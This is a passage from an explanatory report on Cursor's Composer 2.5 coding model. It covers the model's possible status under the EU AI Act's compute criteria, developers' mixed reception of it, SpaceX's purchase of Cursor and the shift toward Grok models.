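A modifier meets the criterion when its share of the total exceeds 25 percent, which is a ratio of one-third to the remainder. Cursor's figures give ratios of 3 for Composer 2 and 5.7 for Composer 2.5, about 9 and 17 times that threshold.

The result does not depend much on how Cursor counted its computation. If only a tenth of it qualified as training, the ratio for Composer 2.5 would still be 0.57. The result would also hold if Cursor started from Composer 2's weights, because the new training alone would use about 2.7 times as much computation as the base. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) advises companies to track successive modifications, since small ones may add up to a new model.

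According to Freshfields, companies that cannot find out or estimate the original model's computation should instead compare their own with a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original is a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ if it is not. The rough estimate for Cursor's part, 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations, is above both thresholds.

This calculation does not show that Cursor has broken the law. The guidelines are not binding, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that each case needs its own assessment. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* says the computation criterion applies together with a material change in generality or systemic risk, which the ratio alone cannot establish. Cursor could also argue that Composer 2.5 is too specialized to count as a general-purpose model. The Commission normally counts any model that generates language and took more than 10²³ operations to train,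 but allows exceptions for models without significant generality.

If Cursor is a provider, its duties cover only its modification. It would have to document the changes and the new training data, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content used for training. The exemptions for open-source models would not apply, because Cursor has not released Composer 2.5's weights.

Companies give the technical documentation to the EU's AI Office on request, so its absence from Cursor's website does not show that Cursor lacks it. The summary of training content must be public, but Cursor's launch post and product page do not include one. The company could have published it elsewhere.

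The Act also has stricter duties for models with systemic risk, including safety evaluations, adversarial testing and reports of serious incidents. It presumes this risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Cursor's training alone would exceed that threshold, although Kimi K2.5's, at an estimated 5.9 × 10²⁴, would not. This conclusion is much less certain than the one about the one-third criterion, because if only a tenth of Cursor's computation counted, even the total for both companies would be about 9.2 × 10²⁴, just under the threshold.

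A provider above the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that its model is not among the most advanced. The European Commission (2025) accepts benchmark results as evidence. This argument would have been difficult for Cursor to make in May 2026, when it advertised scores close to those of Opus 4.7, but would be easier now that newer models are far ahead.

These duties already applied when Cursor released Composer 2.5, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines on August 2, 2026. No authority or commentator appears to have publicly applied the one-third criterion to Cursor.

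## How developers received the model and what followed it

Early users of Composer 2.5 generally liked its speed and price and found it better than Composer 2. They disagreed about whether it could replace Opus or GPT-5.5. Many of their comments are from the days after the release, when Cursor opened a feedback thread on its forum.

### Praise for speed and routine work

One user in the thread was soon doing about 80 percent of their work with Composer 2.5, including building features from tickets, fixing bugs and turning Figma designs into code. When one of the model's plans failed, this user undid the changes, used GPT-5.5 at medium effort to repair the plan, and gave it back to Composer to carry out. Others kept Opus for planning and used cheaper models for implementation. Cursor divided the work similarly when its agents rebuilt SQLite.

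Another user had been spending $1,000 to $2,000 a month on GPT-5.5 and Opus. In a later post in Cursor's thread, this user said they loved the speed of Composer 2.5 Fast and expected "almost the same result" from it for $200 a month.

Reviews on Product Hunt, a site where companies present new products, were similarly positive. One developer, who had built a pipeline that week to automate social media posts, reported that the model stayed coherent across more than 15 files. Another user said after about a day of testing that they no longer needed Opus or GPT-5.5.

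One forum user measured about five tokens per second in the Fast version of Composer 2.5 and called it barely usable. At that rate, the output for an average CursorBench task would take 50 minutes. Artificial Analysis measured much higher speeds for Fast at about the same time, so the user had probably hit a temporary problem.

### Complaints about hard tasks and long sessions

Developers most often complained that Composer 2.5 starts editing before thinking enough. One asked it to fix a security flaw that let users change the price of an item, and got more than 500 lines of code they called a "mess". Given the same prompt, Opus 4.6 at high effort thought for much longer and fixed the flaw in about ten lines. Even the user who planned to replace a $1,000 monthly bill wanted Composer 2.5 to think a little more.

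A more detailed report described a refactor of about 3,000 lines to merge two diverging code paths into one that generates a workout plan, checks it and saves it to a database. Composer 2.5 produced a version that seemed to work, but correcting it took human reviewers and Bugbot, Cursor's automated code reviewer, about 50 more commits. The model often fixed a mistake in one place but left it in another. Some of its small patches also broke unrelated behavior.

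The developer thought the model designed the normal flow of a program well but handled errors and the boundaries between components badly. The resulting bugs can pass a type checker and simple unit tests. The same developer had a good experience using the model for many smaller fixes and found its explanations much improved.

Another user reported having to constantly remind the model of the original goal once a session passed 40,000 tokens, a fifth of its context window. The user rated its attention to detail at about 95 percent of Opus 4.7's, but would not leave it unattended because one mistake could waste hours of work.

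handyai (2026), in *Model Drop*, a newsletter review from release day, gives a partly different account. According to the review, testers on Hacker News and Reddit considered refactors across several files one of the model's strengths, while others saw its work deteriorate over long tasks involving authentication and backend logic. The reviewer called Composer 2.5 a credible model at a very large discount but advised readers to keep Opus for the hardest work. The review also quotes a Hacker News commenter's verdict that "It wasn't even close in practice". In the original comment, that verdict was about Composer 2.

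Some users suspected that the model later got worse. In the forum thread *Composer 2.5 degradation or redirect*, a daily user who had considered it excellent wrote that its quality collapsed after June 20, 2026. The user reported that it no longer recognized the project's user-interface library and built workarounds for its own uncommitted changes. The user suspected that Cursor was secretly sending requests to a cheaper model, but offered no evidence beyond the poor results. An early tester had suspected something similar about Composer 2 in the weeks before it was replaced. Running a fixed set of tasks before and after the supposed change could have tested either claim.

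### Why these accounts are weak evidence

The forum thread contains a few dozen posts about a product with more than a million daily users. People who post are more likely to be enthusiastic or annoyed than the average user, and some posted within minutes or hours of trying the model. Cursor also offered double usage during the first week, which made it easier to overlook a failed attempt.

The comparison between 500 lines and ten is more informative than most because both models received the same prompt. But it covers one task, apparently with one attempt per model, and another attempt might have gone differently. The favorable reports are similarly limited, because a developer who finishes a project with Composer 2.5 cannot know how long it would have taken with Opus.

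No one appears to have published usage figures for Composer 2.5 or a controlled comparison of developers using it and a rival model. Cursor's published results from live traffic are for Composer 1.5. Usage figures would need careful interpretation, because Composer 2.5 was the default model and many people never change a default.

### SpaceX's purchase of Cursor

Cursor began working with SpaceXAI before releasing Composer 2.5. In April 2026, SpaceX obtained the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay $10 billion for the companies' joint work, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. The partnership gave Cursor access to far more computing power for training. On June 1, Composer 2.5 also became available in SpaceXAI's coding tool (Hisokawa, 2026, *Composer 2.5 Launches in Grok Build, Targets Coding Market*).

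SpaceX announced a binding agreement to buy Cursor on June 16, days after going public. It had absorbed Musk's company xAI in February, and xAI's Grok models lagged behind their rivals, especially at writing code (Dina, 2026, *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*). SpaceX agreed to pay entirely in its own shares, valued at their average price over the seven trading days before the deal closed. Cursor would continue as a wholly owned subsidiary.

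Cursor announced on August 14 that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company, and Moon (2026) confirmed the $60 billion price the next day in *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*.

The purchase made Cursor less independent as a seller of other companies' models. OpenAI decided to end direct access to its models on November 12. IDC noted that the decision would also take away Cursor's contractual right to future OpenAI models, though developers could still connect supported ones with their own accounts. OpenAI has since extended the deadline without giving a new date, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026).

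When Cursor took the name Grok Build at the end of November, SpaceX moved its terminal tool onto Cursor's harness. AlternativeTo reports that the tool now supports models from Anthropic and Google, as well as several open-weight models.

### What became of the larger model

When Cursor launched Composer 2.5, it announced that it was also training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI. This model would use ten times as much total computation and run on Colossus 2. In June, Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, previewed a model trained from scratch.

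SpaceXAI and Cursor released their first joint model, Grok 4.5, on July 8. In *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today*, Constantin (2026) described it as a competitor to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

Grok 4.5 is probably the model that Cursor had promised. On its help page, Cursor's *Grok 4.5*, the company calls it the smartest model it has trained, but does not mention training from scratch or a tenfold increase in computation. The timing is at least possible. The earlier rough estimate for Composer 2.5 was 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations, so ten times as much would be 3.9 × 10²⁶. Cursor described Colossus 2 as having the power of a million NVIDIA H100 chips, each of which can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If training used 40 percent of that capacity, it would take

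3.9 × 10²⁶ / (10⁶ × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 9.8 × 10⁵ seconds

or about 11 days. With a quarter of the chips, it would take about 45 days, and Grok 4.5 appeared 51 days after Cursor's announcement. This shows only that the companies had enough time, not that Grok 4.5 was the promised model.

Grok 4.6 followed on August 12. Two days later, Cursor called it "an early look at what we can now build together", which suggests the company expected larger gains later. Grok 4.7 has since come out.

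### Whether developers can still choose Composer 2.5

Composer 2.5 is still available, although Cursor promotes it much less. When Grok 4.5 came out, Cursor told users that it was not retiring Composer. It recommended Grok for the hardest tasks and Composer for everyday coding where speed and cost matter most. According to Tech Dev Notes' log, Grok 4.5's lowest rates were four times those of Composer 2.5 Standard for new input and 2.4 times for output.

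Cursor also steered users toward Grok in the editor. In the forum thread *Cursor IDE force enabling Grok 4.5 and setting as default model*, staff explained that a promotion had suggested Grok 4.5 for new chats, and that a bug could switch users back to Grok after they had chosen another model. Cursor withdrew the promotion. In *Opening a New Tab Automatically Switches Model from Composer 2.5 to Grok*, another user reported that they could still select Composer 2.5, but each new tab switched to Grok 4.5.

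In August, the models menu on Cursor's website listed both Grok and Composer. By early November, the menu on its home page, Cursor's *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, listed only Grok, and the main demonstrations used Grok 4.7. The change affected only the company's advertising. Composer 2.5 remained available in the product, even on the free plan, according to Cursor's help page for the plans introduced in October.

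Cursor's price list includes Composer 2.5 alongside Grok in the $8 plan, with Fast turned off, although Schmalbach (2026) wrote in *Grok Is Killing Cursor* that the plan offered only Grok. Schmalbach, a software developer who is building his own coding tool, was right that Composer had received no new version since May. He considered this a bigger loss to users than the new restrictions on outside models, because many had relied on Composer for everyday coding, though he gave no figures for how many.

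### Two readings of the release

*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, published in The Batch, presented the release as evidence that specialist models are still useful. It argued that Cursor needs a model that solves developers' problems quickly and cheaply, and "doesn't need a generalist model". It added that a model and its harness work better together when the model is trained inside that harness.

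Skeptics expect general models to keep pulling ahead, and point out that Composer 2.5 depends on another company's base model. One user in Cursor's thread asked why the company had not switched to Kimi K2.6, which they considered more powerful. Another replied that adapting a new model takes time and computing power. Moonshot AI had released K2.6 on April 20, four weeks before Composer 2.5 came out, so Composer 2.5 launched on an outdated base, as will often happen to companies that build on someone else's model.

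Later events support the skeptics' doubts about Composer's ability. Cursor described Grok 4.5 as a general model that was also better at coding than Composer, and newer general models score well above Composer on CursorBench. The decision to put later work into Grok is weaker evidence, because Cursor's new owner already had the Grok brand and a business reason to promote it.

The Batch's argument about cost has held up better. In October, Schmalbach listed an average cost per CursorBench task of $0.68 for Composer 2.5, $3.97 for Opus 5.5 at high effort and $6.01 for Grok 4.7 at its best setting. Dividing these costs by the models' success rates of 27.7, 56.0 and 46.3 percent gives about $2.50, $7 and $13 per solved task. But this leaves out the time developers spend finding and fixing failures, and Composer failed nearly three quarters of the tasks. Its low price is therefore most useful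 for routine work, where mistakes are easier to spot.

The argument for training a model to fit its harness also applies to general models. IDC expects OpenAI's withdrawal to push coding companies to integrate models and harnesses more closely, and sees Cursor's harness as a way for SpaceX to make Grok, a general model, more competitive.
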